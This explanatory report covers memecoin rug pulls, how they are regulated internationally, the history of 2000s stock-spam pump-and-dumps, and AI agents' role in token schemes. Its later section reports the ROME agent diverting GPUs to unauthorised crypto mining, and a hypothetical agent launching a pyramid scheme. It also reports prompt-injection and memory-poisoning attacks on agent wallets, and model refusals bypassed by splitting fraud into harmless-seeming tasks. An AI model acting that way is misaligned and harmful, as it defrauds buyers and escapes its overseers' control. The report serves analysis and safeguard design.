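In February 2025 House Democrats proposed banning the president, members of Congress and other senior officials from issuing tokens, but the proposal did not become law. Limits on officials' crypto profits later became one of the disputes over the Clarity Act. Hughes Hubbard's *The Clarity Act Advances* reports that these limits were still under negotiation after a Senate committee approved the bill 15 to 9 in May 2026.

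California enacted its own law in September 2026 barring officials from issuing memecoins. The ban is much easier to apply than fraud law because it does not require proof of the official's intent or buyers' losses. But it is unclear whether the ban covers an official who only supports a memecoin, as Milei says he did.

### Other countries

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since December 30, 2024, doesn't rely on the Howey test and covers most tokens whether or not they resemble an investment. Anyone offering a token to the public must generally publish a document describing it and its risks, but offers below €1 million over twelve months are exempt. Nearly every ordinary memecoin scheme would be well under that limit.

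The EU also bans insider dealing and market manipulation in crypto. One of its examples of manipulation is owning a token, recommending it in the media without disclosing that interest, and profiting from the effect on its price. This example closely fits a promoter who was given free tokens. But the ban covers only tokens that are on a regulated trading platform or have been submitted for admission to one, so a coin that exists only on a launchpad may fall outside it.

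The United Kingdom has concentrated on advertising. Since October 2023, promoting crypto to British consumers without approval has been a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, and new customers must see risk warnings and wait 24 hours before investing. In December 2024 the financial regulator warned that the launchpad Pump.fun wasn't authorised, and the site blocked British users within days. This kept ordinary consumers off the site without anyone having to prove fraud, though some users could probably still reach Pump.fun's program through other websites. British rules against crypto market abuse are due to start in October 2027.

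South Korea has the harshest penalties of the four. A law that took effect in July 2024 punishes crypto price manipulation with at least a year in prison or a fine of three to five times the profit. If the profit exceeds 5 billion won, about $3.5 million, the sentence can be life. Prosecutors brought their first manipulation case under the law in January 2025, about three months after the trading in question. They can move this quickly because Korean exchanges watch for suspicious trades and report them, but no company does this for trades on Pump.fun.

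Argentina has mostly had to apply its ordinary fraud and public ethics laws to LIBRA. Its Anti-Corruption Office cleared Milei of an ethics violation in June 2025, reasoning that he had posted from a personal account. The criminal case was dismissed, and that dismissal is under appeal. Unless the appeal succeeds, a president can promote a token in Argentina with less legal risk than a paid influencer would face in London.

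A Chinese court went much further than any of these in a case about an ordinary small rug pull. In 2022 a student, Yang Qichao, created a token with the same name as an existing project and withdrew its liquidity 24 seconds after a buyer spent about $50,000. The court convicted him of fraud in February 2024 and sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. He appealed, and his lawyers argued that the buyer was an experienced speculator who understood the risk.

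### How long it takes, and how rarely it happens

Charges came after about ten weeks in the Frosties case and about a year in the Mutant Ape Planet case. In the SafeMoon case, charges came 32 months after the token's launch, and Karony was sentenced almost five years after it. The FBI's undercover operation was faster because agents were collecting evidence while the offences took place. When investigators discover a rug pull afterwards, a fair estimate seems to be one to three years until charges and two to five until a final result.

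These are the cases that prosecutors chose to bring and could solve, so they probably make enforcement look quicker than it is. The typical operator on Solana starts taking profits within about half an hour. No court can act in that time, so prosecution can only punish operators, deter them or recover what they haven't spent.

Nobody publishes a count of rug pull prosecutions, but they are clearly rare compared with the number of schemes. Chen and colleagues labelled 76,469 tokens as rug pulls in half a year on three Solana exchanges, or about 153,000 a year at that pace. Even if the world's prosecutors brought 100 cases a year, far more than the publicly known cases suggest, they would cover about one token in 1,500.

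That comparison exaggerates the failure, because many of those tokens had no real victims and one conviction can stop someone who has launched hundreds. Counting operators instead of tokens would be fairer. Chen and colleagues found 7,322 addresses that made money in that half-year, so at that rate 100 prosecutions a year would reach about one profitable address in 150. Some operators used several addresses, so the share of operators prosecuted would be a little higher.

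Prosecutors also choose larger cases, so someone who steals millions faces a much greater risk of prosecution than someone who takes $1,000. US prosecutors generally have five years to bring a wire fraud charge, and the transactions will still be on the ledger, so an operator can't count on being forgotten.

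## Stock-touting email in the 2000s

US authorities had already dealt with one kind of pump-and-dump that relied on software. In the mid-2000s, spammers bought penny stocks (cheap shares in small companies), sent millions of emails recommending them, and sold to the people who took the advice. Pump groups later did much the same on Telegram, except that they messaged people who had chosen to join rather than sending unsolicited email.

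### How a campaign worked

Most of the stocks were quoted on Pink Sheets, a service for shares that weren't listed on a major exchange. Pink Sheets set no standards for the companies, which needed only a registered dealer willing to quote a price. Few people traded these shares, so a small rush of buyers could move the price.

The emails were very cheap to send because they came from botnets, networks of home computers that criminals had infected and could control remotely. Frieder and Zittrain (2007) point out in *Spam Works* that stock spammers also didn't need to collect payments from buyers, which investigators can trace when someone advertises pills by email. Victims bought the stock through their own brokers and never dealt with the spammer.

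The SEC (2007) gives the example of Apparel Manufacturing Associates. On Friday, December 15, 2006, 3,500 of its shares traded, worth about $210, and the price closed at 6 cents. Over the weekend, spammers promised "huge news" and a price of $1. On Monday, 484,568 shares traded and the price passed 19 cents. It reached 45 cents two days later and had fallen to 10 cents by December 27.

### What the spammers gained and the buyers lost

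The average campaign moved prices much less than the dramatic examples the SEC chose. Böhme and Holz (2006) were among the first to measure the effect. *On the effects of stock spam e-mails* (Hanke and Hauser, 2008) found that the spam affected prices, trading volume and volatility. *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails* (Hu, McInish and Zeng, 2009) covered the longest period.

| Study | Sample | Up to or on the main day of spam | Afterwards |
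|---|---|---|---|
| Böhme and Holz | 111 stocks, mostly in 2005 | A rise | The rise disappeared within four days |
| Frieder and Zittrain | Over 500 stocks, January 2004 to July 2005 | +4.29% | −5.37% by two days after the campaign |
| Hanke and Hauser | Stocks touted in 2005 | +1.9% | −1.3% on the following days |
| Hu, McInish and Zeng | 675 campaigns, November 2004 to August 2007 | +1.2% | −10.7% by five days after the campaign |

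Frieder and Zittrain's percentages are for the more heavily touted half of the campaigns they studied. The gain is for someone who bought the day before the emails began and sold on the day the number of emails peaked, while the loss is for someone who bought at the closing price on that peak day.

The agreement between the studies is a little weaker as evidence because all but Frieder and Zittrain's used the same spam archive, which the programmer Leonard Richardson had collected. Frieder and Zittrain searched 1.8 million spam messages, found 75,415 likely stock touts and checked them by hand in groups.

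The researchers could not see the spammers' accounts, so they estimated the gains from hypothetical trades. Someone who put $1,000 into the stock behind each of the 420 heavily touted campaigns in Frieder and Zittrain's study would have made about $18,000 before costs. A spammer who got the shares cheaply from company insiders could have made far more.

### Separating the spam from earlier price moves

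A spammer might pick a stock that is already rising, or push up its price by buying shares. The later fall could then be a correction that would have happened without the emails.

Frieder and Zittrain first compared the touted stocks with 525 others chosen at random from Pink Sheets. The touted stocks' daily returns were 0.7 percentage points higher until the emails peaked and 1.06 points lower afterwards. Only the second difference was clearly larger than chance would explain.

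They then matched each touted stock with a small company's NASDAQ stock that had risen by about the same amount over the same days. If the falls were only corrections, both groups should have fallen equally, but the touted stocks did significantly worse. Matching stocks on price and recent trading volume instead gave a similar result.

This is good evidence that the fall was related to the spam. It is weaker evidence about the rise, because the spammers' own purchases could have caused part of it. Böhme and Holz's comparison was weaker because they measured the touted stocks against market indexes, which behave very differently from rarely traded shares.

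The effect on trading volume was much clearer. In Frieder and Zittrain's data, a stock from the touted group was the most heavily traded on 4% of days without spam and 70% of days with it. Hanke and Hauser also found that sending emails several days in a row kept demand up, which gave the spammers more time to sell.

Spammers needed very few recipients to buy the stock. Frieder and Zittrain suggest about 36 buyers per million emails, assuming that spammers sent 10 million emails about a stock and each buyer spent $100. They based this on $36,842 of trading in the most heavily touted stock on its busiest day. That total seems low, since Hu, McInish and Zeng found average trading of about $217,000 on spam days. But under the same assumptions, even $217,000 would imply only about 200 buyers per million emails, and some of those trades would have been the spammers' own.

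Many buyers ignored an explicit warning. About 60% of the emails Hu, McInish and Zeng examined included a disclosure in small print, often saying that someone had paid for the message and planned to sell the stock. Stocks touted only in emails with disclosures attracted less extra trading, but their prices still fell afterwards. Disclosure therefore helped somewhat, and one could expect it to help buyers of a celebrity's memecoin about as much.

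### Alan Ralsky's company

Alan Ralsky, a Michigan spammer who called himself the "Godfather of Spam", ran the best-documented operation. It was organised much like a business, according to the Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Three Co-Conspirators Sentenced* (2009). Ralsky was chief executive and dealmaker. His son-in-law, Scott Bradley, handled finance and operations, and John Bown, who ran an internet company, managed the technology.

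How Wai John Hui represented the companies whose shares the group promoted. He was also chief executive of one of them, China World Trade, the most heavily touted stock in Frieder and Zittrain's data.

The group made nearly $3 million in the summer of 2005, according to CNNMoney's *'Godfather of Spam' going to prison* (2009). It relied on a stockbroker, Gregg Berger, to turn its shares into money. Berger opened accounts in New York for the group, traded on its instructions instead of those of the named account holders, and had the proceeds sent to bank accounts the group controlled.

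Berger sold about 30 million shares for roughly $30 million between 2005 and 2007 and earned more than $600,000 in commission, according to the Department of Justice's *New York Stock Broker Sentenced to Prison in International Stock Fraud Scheme*. The $30 million is the proceeds before subtracting the cost of the shares and the spam, which the department doesn't give.

Judge Marianne Battani sentenced Ralsky and Hui to 51 months in prison, Bradley to 40, Bown to 32 and Berger to 24. The five men together forfeited $1.72 million, less than 6% of what Berger's sales had brought in.

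### Why the emails declined

On March 8, 2007, the SEC suspended trading in 35 touted stocks for ten business days, the most it had ever suspended over spam. It estimated that spammers were sending 100 million stock emails a week. By October the SEC was taking credit for a large decline in stock spam. It cited the security company Symantec, which had found 30% less of it in the first half of 2007 than in the previous six months.

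Suspensions could plausibly hurt spammers. Varma, in *SEC wants to hurt stock spammers*, argues that this was the suspensions' real purpose, since a spammer who has already bought the shares can't sell them while trading is suspended. Hu, McInish and Zeng also found that campaigns stopped working. Before March 2007, prices rose by an average of 1.3% on the peak day. Afterwards they fell by 1.2%, though with only 35 campaigns this could easily be chance.

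But the decline seems to have started before the SEC acted. Monthly spam complaints to the agency peaked at 221,036 in December 2006 and had fallen to 166,741 in February. They reached 67,785 in September, so about a third of the total decline came before the suspensions.

Hu, McInish and Zeng's data also suggest that stock email had declined before the suspensions. Their archive received an average of 51 stock emails a day before the suspensions, but only 1,533 in the first eight months of 2007. Even if all of those had arrived before March 8, the average for that period would have been just 23 a day.

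Security companies disagreed on how much stock spam was left. Prince (2007), in *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*, reports that Marshal saw it fall from 50% of all spam in February to 5% in June, while Sophos still put it at 25% and said the figure had hardly changed. Graham Cluley of Sophos called the trading suspensions a "minor inconvenience" for spammers, who could switch to other stocks.

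Better filters may also have contributed. Spammers had been putting their messages into images that filters couldn't easily read, and IBM found that these images peaked at about half of all spam in early 2007, according to ITBusiness.ca. Some spammers then moved to PDF attachments, which suggests that filters were catching the images. But spammers can make up for blocked messages by sending more, and nobody measured how many people the filters kept from buying.

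After a suspension, brokers were supposed to review a company's information before quoting its shares again. This doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since 38 of the first 39 suspended stocks returned to trading, according to Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown*. Spam campaigns could still work after the SEC's crackdown. That August, a record wave pushed shares in Prime Time Group up 25% in a day.

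Ralsky's prosecution came too late to explain the decline in 2007, because the indictment wasn't public until January 2008, but it might have contributed to a later fall. SPAMfighter's *Global State of Spam Points to Increased Use of Text* reports that stock emails dropped from 25% of spam to 2% in the first half of 2008, according to the security company BitDefender. People at security companies disagreed at the time about whether prosecuting well-known spammers made a difference. In CRN's *Ralsky Indictment Won't Reduce Spam*, one says that such cases are "not even a blip on the radar screen", while another says that they slow spam down because a handful of people send half of it.

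Buyers may also have stopped believing the emails. Marshal suggested overuse as one possible cause, which would be consistent with the disappearance of the price rises. But Frieder and Zittrain found that each additional spam report was associated with a larger increase in trading in 2005 than in 2004, so buyers hadn't learned to distrust the emails by then. No later study separates the effect of buyers' distrust from the effects of filters and suspensions.

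The suspensions are the best-supported explanation for the decline, though they probably sped it up rather than started it. Filters are a reasonable second explanation. Neither ended the practice for good, and stock touts were again the leading topic of spam in March 2013, according to Word to the Wise's *Pump-and-dump Spam is Back!* (2013).

Grooten (2017), in *Mostly blocked, but still good enough*, describes another revival of stock-touting email, by the Necurs botnet. Most of the filters he tested blocked every message in one campaign, yet the stock's price rose. He suggests that a few readers, or trading programs that detected the mentions, may have been enough to raise it.

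### The same scheme with memecoins

In January 2018 the Necurs botnet promoted a cryptocurrency, Swisscoin, instead of a stock. Grooten (2018), in *Necurs pump-and-dump spam campaign pushes obscure cryptocurrency*, estimates that the botnet sent tens of millions of emails. Necurs automated only the advertising, but launchpads later automated much of the rest of the scheme.

| Step | Stock spam | Memecoin on a launchpad |
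|---|---|---|
| Getting something to sell | Buy shares in an existing company or make a deal with its insiders | Create a token in seconds |
| Opening a market | Find a dealer willing to quote the stock | The launchpad's program does it |
| Reaching buyers | A botnet sends millions of emails | The launchpad lists the token, bots may buy it, and some operators pay promoters |
| Selling | A broker places the orders | The operator's wallet trades with the curve or pool |
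| Getting dollars | The broker sends the money to a bank | The operator usually needs a centralised exchange |

Stock spammers had a limited supply of companies to promote. Richardson's archive, collected over almost three years, contains emails about 785 companies. Pump.fun's users create that many tokens in about 20 minutes, at the rate in Gafarov's longer record from September 2026.

A broker could refuse an order, demand a commission or give evidence. Berger took about 2% of the sales and kept accounts that investigators could examine. A liquidity pool also charges a fee, but it fills every valid order, and there is no broker to give evidence. The ledger records the trades but not the operator's name.

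The SEC's main tool, ordering dealers to stop trading a stock, can't be used on an ordinary Uniswap pool either, because nobody can suspend one. A company running a launchpad could at least hide a token from its website, but most schemes would be over before anyone decided to.

Memecoin buyers also face fewer delays. Someone who received a stock email had to place an order through a brokerage account. Frieder and Zittrain proposed adding steps before people could buy penny stocks, to give them time to think. Britain's 24-hour wait for new crypto customers applies the same idea, but a memecoin buyer with a funded wallet can buy in seconds.

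Promotion is in one respect harder to automate now than when a botnet could put a stock in front of millions of strangers. A new token competes with tens of thousands of others launched the same day, so operators often still pay promoters.

Cashing out has changed least. Ralsky's group needed accounts in other people's names and a broker to move the money to banks. A memecoin operator can sell without either, but usually still needs an exchange account to turn the crypto into dollars.

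## Automated launches and AI agents

Ralsky's stock-spam group needed people to obtain and sell its shares, but software might be able to run an entire memecoin scheme. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by using a language model to plan, to write and to operate tools such as a crypto wallet. Unlike an ordinary script, it can talk to strangers and change its plans.

### What each step needs

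| Step | Ordinary scripts | AI agents so far | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a token | Do it by the hundred | Have done it through launch bots | Setting up the program |
| Funding it | Can spread money over many wallets | Have held and spent money | Supplying the first money, in the best-known cases |
| Drawing attention | Fake trades and post simple comments | At least two have attracted large audiences | Other people often spread the story |
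| Selling | Do it within seconds | Some can trade, though few clearly do so alone | Nothing |
| Cashing out | Can send crypto to an exchange | One has paid people for errands | Passing an exchange's identity check |

Scripts could create and sell tokens years before language models had crypto wallets. The BNB Smart Chain address that created an average of at least 26 tokens a day was active in 2021. AI agents therefore add little to creating and selling tokens, but they could make more difference to promotion, which scripts do poorly.

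### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The best-known agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey developed from conversations between two AI models and connected to an X account. Investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), Ayrey said Andreessen had first checked privately that the bot was autonomous. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC.

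The bot often posted about a crude internet meme called goatse. On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of these posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created it. The Defiant, a crypto news site, reported that people who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, until it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." The token had started on Pump.fun with a quoted value of $4,000 and soon reached $19 million.

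Humans therefore performed most of the steps. A stranger created the token, and traders bought it and asked the bot to endorse it. The bot supplied the joke and the audience, much as a celebrity would.

It is also unclear how independent the bot was. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* calls Ayrey its "human operator". The AI company Nous Research points out that he had access to both the X account and the wallet's key, so outsiders couldn't verify who was acting. BeInCrypto reports that GOAT fell 50% in a day when a typo made people suspect that a human was writing the posts. The price partly recovered after Ayrey explained that the model could make such mistakes. He owned 1.25 million GOAT, about 0.1% of a standard Pump.fun supply.

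*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Truth Terminal's holdings were worth $37.5 million in December 2024. Yu and colleagues put the funds it managed at $17,485 in November 2025. The two figures may cover different wallets, so the actual fall may have been smaller.

### Bots that create tokens on request

Other bots, such as Bankrbot, create a token whenever someone asks. In March 2025, Bankrbot created several tokens during an exchange on X with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and then stopped responding to Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) found no harm. The headline exaggerates, since Bankrbot did what its makers had built it to do.

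Launches through such tools multiplied in early 2026. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports that Clanker, a launchpad for AI agents on the Base network, produced 21,870 tokens on February 2. That is about as many as Pump.fun averaged per day in September 2025. A newer launchpad, Clawnch, had let bots create more than 8,600 tokens and collect over $1.3 million in trading fees, or about $150 per token.

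These counts show that bots can launch tokens in bulk, but they don't show who decided to launch them. In practice, the fees belong to whoever controls the bots' wallets.

CLAWD, one of the most heavily traded tokens on Clanker, originated in a similar way to GOAT. It was named after an agent built by Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation, who said neither he nor the agent had created it. A stranger launched it the day after the agent appeared and directed all the trading fees to the agent.

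### Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 mistake

In February 2026 a developer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and the ability to trade, and told it to have fun. The developer, pashpashpash, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply and a share of every trade. The agent began buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who begged for money online.

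A software error then ended the agent's session. The developer started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations, which described the gifts but not the 5% holding. When someone asked for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all. The tokens had a quoted value of about $450,000.

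The recipient sold immediately and received only around $40,000, according to CryptoRank, because the pool held about $300,000. If half of that was in SOL, the sale should have returned about $110,000 under the pool formula. The recipient may have received less because other people sold first or because the pool was smaller than reported.

The mistake also brought publicity, which led strangers to trade the token more. The agent collected fees on those trades without having to persuade anyone to buy a particular coin, and its wallet ended the day with over $300,000. CryptoRank suggests someone may have staged the event, and says the agent issued the token itself, which contradicts the developer's account. In either case, a person gave the agent its money, accounts and freedom to spend.

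### Did any agent launch a token unprompted?

Token launches by AI agents are most likely to be found on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) draws on 2.19 million posts from the network's first two months. Of these, 62.8% were token transactions, nearly all of them short commands that claimed units of an existing token. A much smaller number contained commands to launch new tokens.

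People had set up most of this activity. Outside developers introduced the token system, and operators configured their agents to use it. Ayan could not tell whether a given account was an autonomous agent, an agent following a person's instructions or a person posting directly.

Other studies give more reasons for doubt:

- *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same token command 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and suggests that a small number of operators ran many of the accounts promoting tokens.
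- Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. The site's most famous stories, such as agents founding religions, turned out to be overwhelmingly human-driven.
- *When Agents Talk* (2026) traced one large set of posts about automated trading signals, which it classed as a scam, to only two accounts.
- *Form Without Function* (2026) checked a small sample of crypto transactions mentioned on the site. Several had happened well before the posts, so the posts can't have caused them.

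Counts of agents can mislead in the same way as counts of tokens. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered under a shared blockchain standard and found that 49.5% were empty entries, 47.0% were unused templates, and only 0.9% looked like genuine, active agents.

None of these studies establishes that an agent decided to launch a token without a person's instruction. Someone may have let an agent do so and not published the details, but the large launch counts are not evidence that this happened.

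### Agents that were supposed to invest

"AI agent" has also been a successful theme for selling tokens. The investment-agent tokens that Yu and colleagues studied fell by an average of 93%, compared with a largest fall of 54% for SOL in the same period. Axelrod's token reached a market value of $22.7 million, about 10,000 times the $2,244 its agent managed at its peak, so buyers were clearly paying for something other than the agent's investments.

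Yu and colleagues also examined ten projects closely and found that only three actively traded with pooled money. Even when a wallet was public, they couldn't confirm that software was making the decisions, because the ledger doesn't show who started a transaction. By September 2025, more than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals, a launchpad for AI agents, but its team said few could do anything advanced.

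The team behind ElizaOS, software for building such agents, said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which most agents did worse over four months than someone who held the stocks in the Dow Jones index. These assessments are weak evidence about current agents because language models have improved a great deal since then. They are also irrelevant to rug pulls, whose operators profit from owning the token supply and don't need to predict the market.

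Patlan and colleagues built more than 150 blockchain tasks, such as transfers and trades, to test whether attackers could trick AI agents into misusing funds. In a separate demonstration, an ElizaOS agent sent them a small amount of real ether after they asked for it in a reply on X. Warning the agent about outside text stopped this simple attack, but not one that planted false records in its memory. Additional training worked better than the warning. An agent that collected money from a scheme could therefore lose it to another fraudster.

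None of these tests measures whether an agent would agree to run a rug pull, or how much it would make.

### The argument for a new kind of harm

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that the combination is dangerous even if neither part is new. With ordinary money, a bank can block or reverse a payment and usually knows who made it. On a blockchain, generally nobody can do either, and a program can pay out automatically when someone meets its conditions. The paper, which appeared in July 2025 and has since been revised, derives three kinds of harm from this:

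- **Autonomy:** nobody may be able to stop a harmful agent's payments or remove a program it has put on a blockchain.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may not know which agent is responsible, or whether an agent is involved at all.
- **Automaticity:** guaranteed payment lets an agent recruit helpers who don't trust it or know what it is.

Marino and Juels illustrate the argument with an operator who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme, though the operator didn't ask it to defraud anyone. Switching off the agent doesn't remove the scheme's program from the blockchain, so the program can keep taking money from new victims.

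One real incident partly supports this concern. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent built by a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba. Firewall alerts showed attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the team first suspected an ordinary security breach but then traced the activity to the agent. Without being prompted to, it had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from its own training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team then tightened restrictions and changed the training.

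ROME is good evidence that an agent can start trying to obtain crypto without being told to, but it is weaker evidence about fraud, because mining doesn't require deceiving a buyer.

Marino and Juels acknowledge an obvious objection, that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. They reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may pursue goals nobody intended. The objection seems strong for rug pulls, since pseudonymous people with scripts already run them in bulk. A pyramid scheme also suits the argument better than a memecoin, because it can collect money for years, whereas most memecoins lose their buyers within hours. A fraud that no human chose to commit would be new, and it would be a serious problem for the law even if it earned very little.

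### How much would an agent change?

Like people and scripts, an AI agent could launch tokens on Pump.fun around the clock at almost no cost, without disclosing who was behind them, and could react to news within seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that when the singer Dolly Parton died in August 2026, people rushed to launch tokens with names such as "RIP Dolly Parton" on two blockchains, and insiders sold near the peak. An agent that was a minute faster would still have competed for buyers with every other version of the token.

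Rival bots would also compete for the early profits, as they do when humans run the launch. Better timing of sales might not help much, because in Gafarov's simulation, reacting to other traders' purchases added little to the launching team's result.

Attention mattered much more, so agents would most plausibly have a larger effect by attracting more of it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist quoted by the BBC, expects people to use tools like Truth Terminal "to convince people to send their owners money." An agent can hold a separate conversation with each potential buyer, whereas a botnet sent everyone much the same email. If that persuaded even a few more people per token, it could matter more than any gain in speed. But the two famous agents became popular partly because they were unusual, an advantage that a large number of imitators could not all share.

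Public records and identity checks at exchanges would constrain an agent as they do a person. Marino and Juels see the conversion of crypto into ordinary money as the main point of control, though they warn that the checks have gaps. An agent may also need dollars less than a human criminal does. Lobstar Wilde paid strangers $500 each for errands, and an agent could in principle pay for computing power with crypto.

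### An illustrative yearly income

The most useful starting point is the median result for the 78 large Solana groups that Chen and colleagues identified. This calculation turns it into a yearly income for one agent:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent matches the median large group's takings for half a year | $5,052 |
| It does equally well in the other half | $10,104 |
| It takes the same amount of SOL, but SOL is worth $102 instead of $160 | About $6,400 |
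| The model, data and servers cost $10 a day | About $2,800 |

The calculation also assumes that the agent launches about 97 tokens a year, pays no promoters or tax, and cashes out everything without having any funds frozen. It treats the published takings as complete and net of trading fees. The $160 is a typical SOL price for early 2025, and the $10 is a guess. The result may be too high for a beginner, because the sample excludes small groups and operators who quickly gave up.

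A more generous estimate uses Gafarov's median group, which gained 10.4 SOL in a recording of one to three and a half days. A group that gained that much every week would make about 541 SOL a year, or $55,000 before costs. But there is no good evidence that a typical group can keep up that pace, since few of the wallets appeared in a second recording.

Someone running 100 agents would make about $280,000 a year if each earned the lower amount. Together the agents would launch 9,700 tokens, less than a fifth of what Pump.fun's users launched per day in late September 2026, so they would hardly crowd the market. But each copy might not do as well as the first, since scripts have let operators multiply their launches cheaply for years and the median large group still earned little. The best group, however, made almost $1 million, so an agent unusually good at finding buyers could earn far more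 than this estimate.

### Who would be liable

An AI agent can't be imprisoned, and the law doesn't treat it as a person who can be sued, so any case has to be against people or companies unless agents gain legal personhood. Ayrey has sought that status for Truth Terminal, according to the BBC.

An operator who tells an agent to defraud buyers would be the easiest to convict, because they are using the agent as a tool, just as Ralsky used a botnet. Someone who only tells an agent to make money, as in Marino and Juels' scenario, would be harder to convict. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and the operator may not have known what the agent was doing. That defence would weaken if the operator found out and kept the money.

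Prosecutors might have better evidence in cases involving AI agents than in ordinary memecoin cases, because an agent's instructions and messages are often stored as text. A seized computer could show what the operator asked for and when they learned of the fraud. Civil claims could succeed without proof of intent, for example under New York's Martin Act or by showing that the operator was careless.

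Buyers would find it harder to hold the model's developer or the launchpad responsible. They would probably have to show that the company knew about the danger or should have prevented it, and courts have not yet decided in the lawsuits against Pump.fun how far a launchpad's responsibility goes. For tokens such as GOAT and CLAWD, the first target would be the stranger who created the token, but an operator who accepted fees while the agent promoted it could face claims as a paid promoter.

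### Which safeguards would help

Marino and Juels propose testing agents before release to see whether they create scam programs or try to hide transactions. They also suggest spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature, monitoring for harmful transactions and switches that can shut down programs an agent has deployed.

A spending limit would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but it would barely affect a scheme that costs a few dollars to start. Requiring a human signature protects an owner from the agent's mistakes, but not buyers from a dishonest owner, who would sign. Shutdown switches would work for a program the agent wrote itself. A Pump.fun token runs on the launchpad's program, so Pump.fun would have to provide the switch.

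AI companies generally prohibit fraud, and their models can refuse a request to cheat buyers. Models refuse less reliably when the request is split into several tasks, because creating a token, writing a post about it and selling it are each legal on their own. An operator can also use a model that runs on their own computer, or an ordinary script, which has no refusal mechanism.

Launchpads are better placed to act because they can see the whole sequence. They could limit how many tokens one customer launches, but they would need a way to recognise a customer who uses many wallets. Without such limits on Moltbook, one bot registered more than 500,000 accounts, according to a security firm cited by The Defiant. Higher trading fees would work equally well against people, scripts and AI agents, and would not require identifying the operator.
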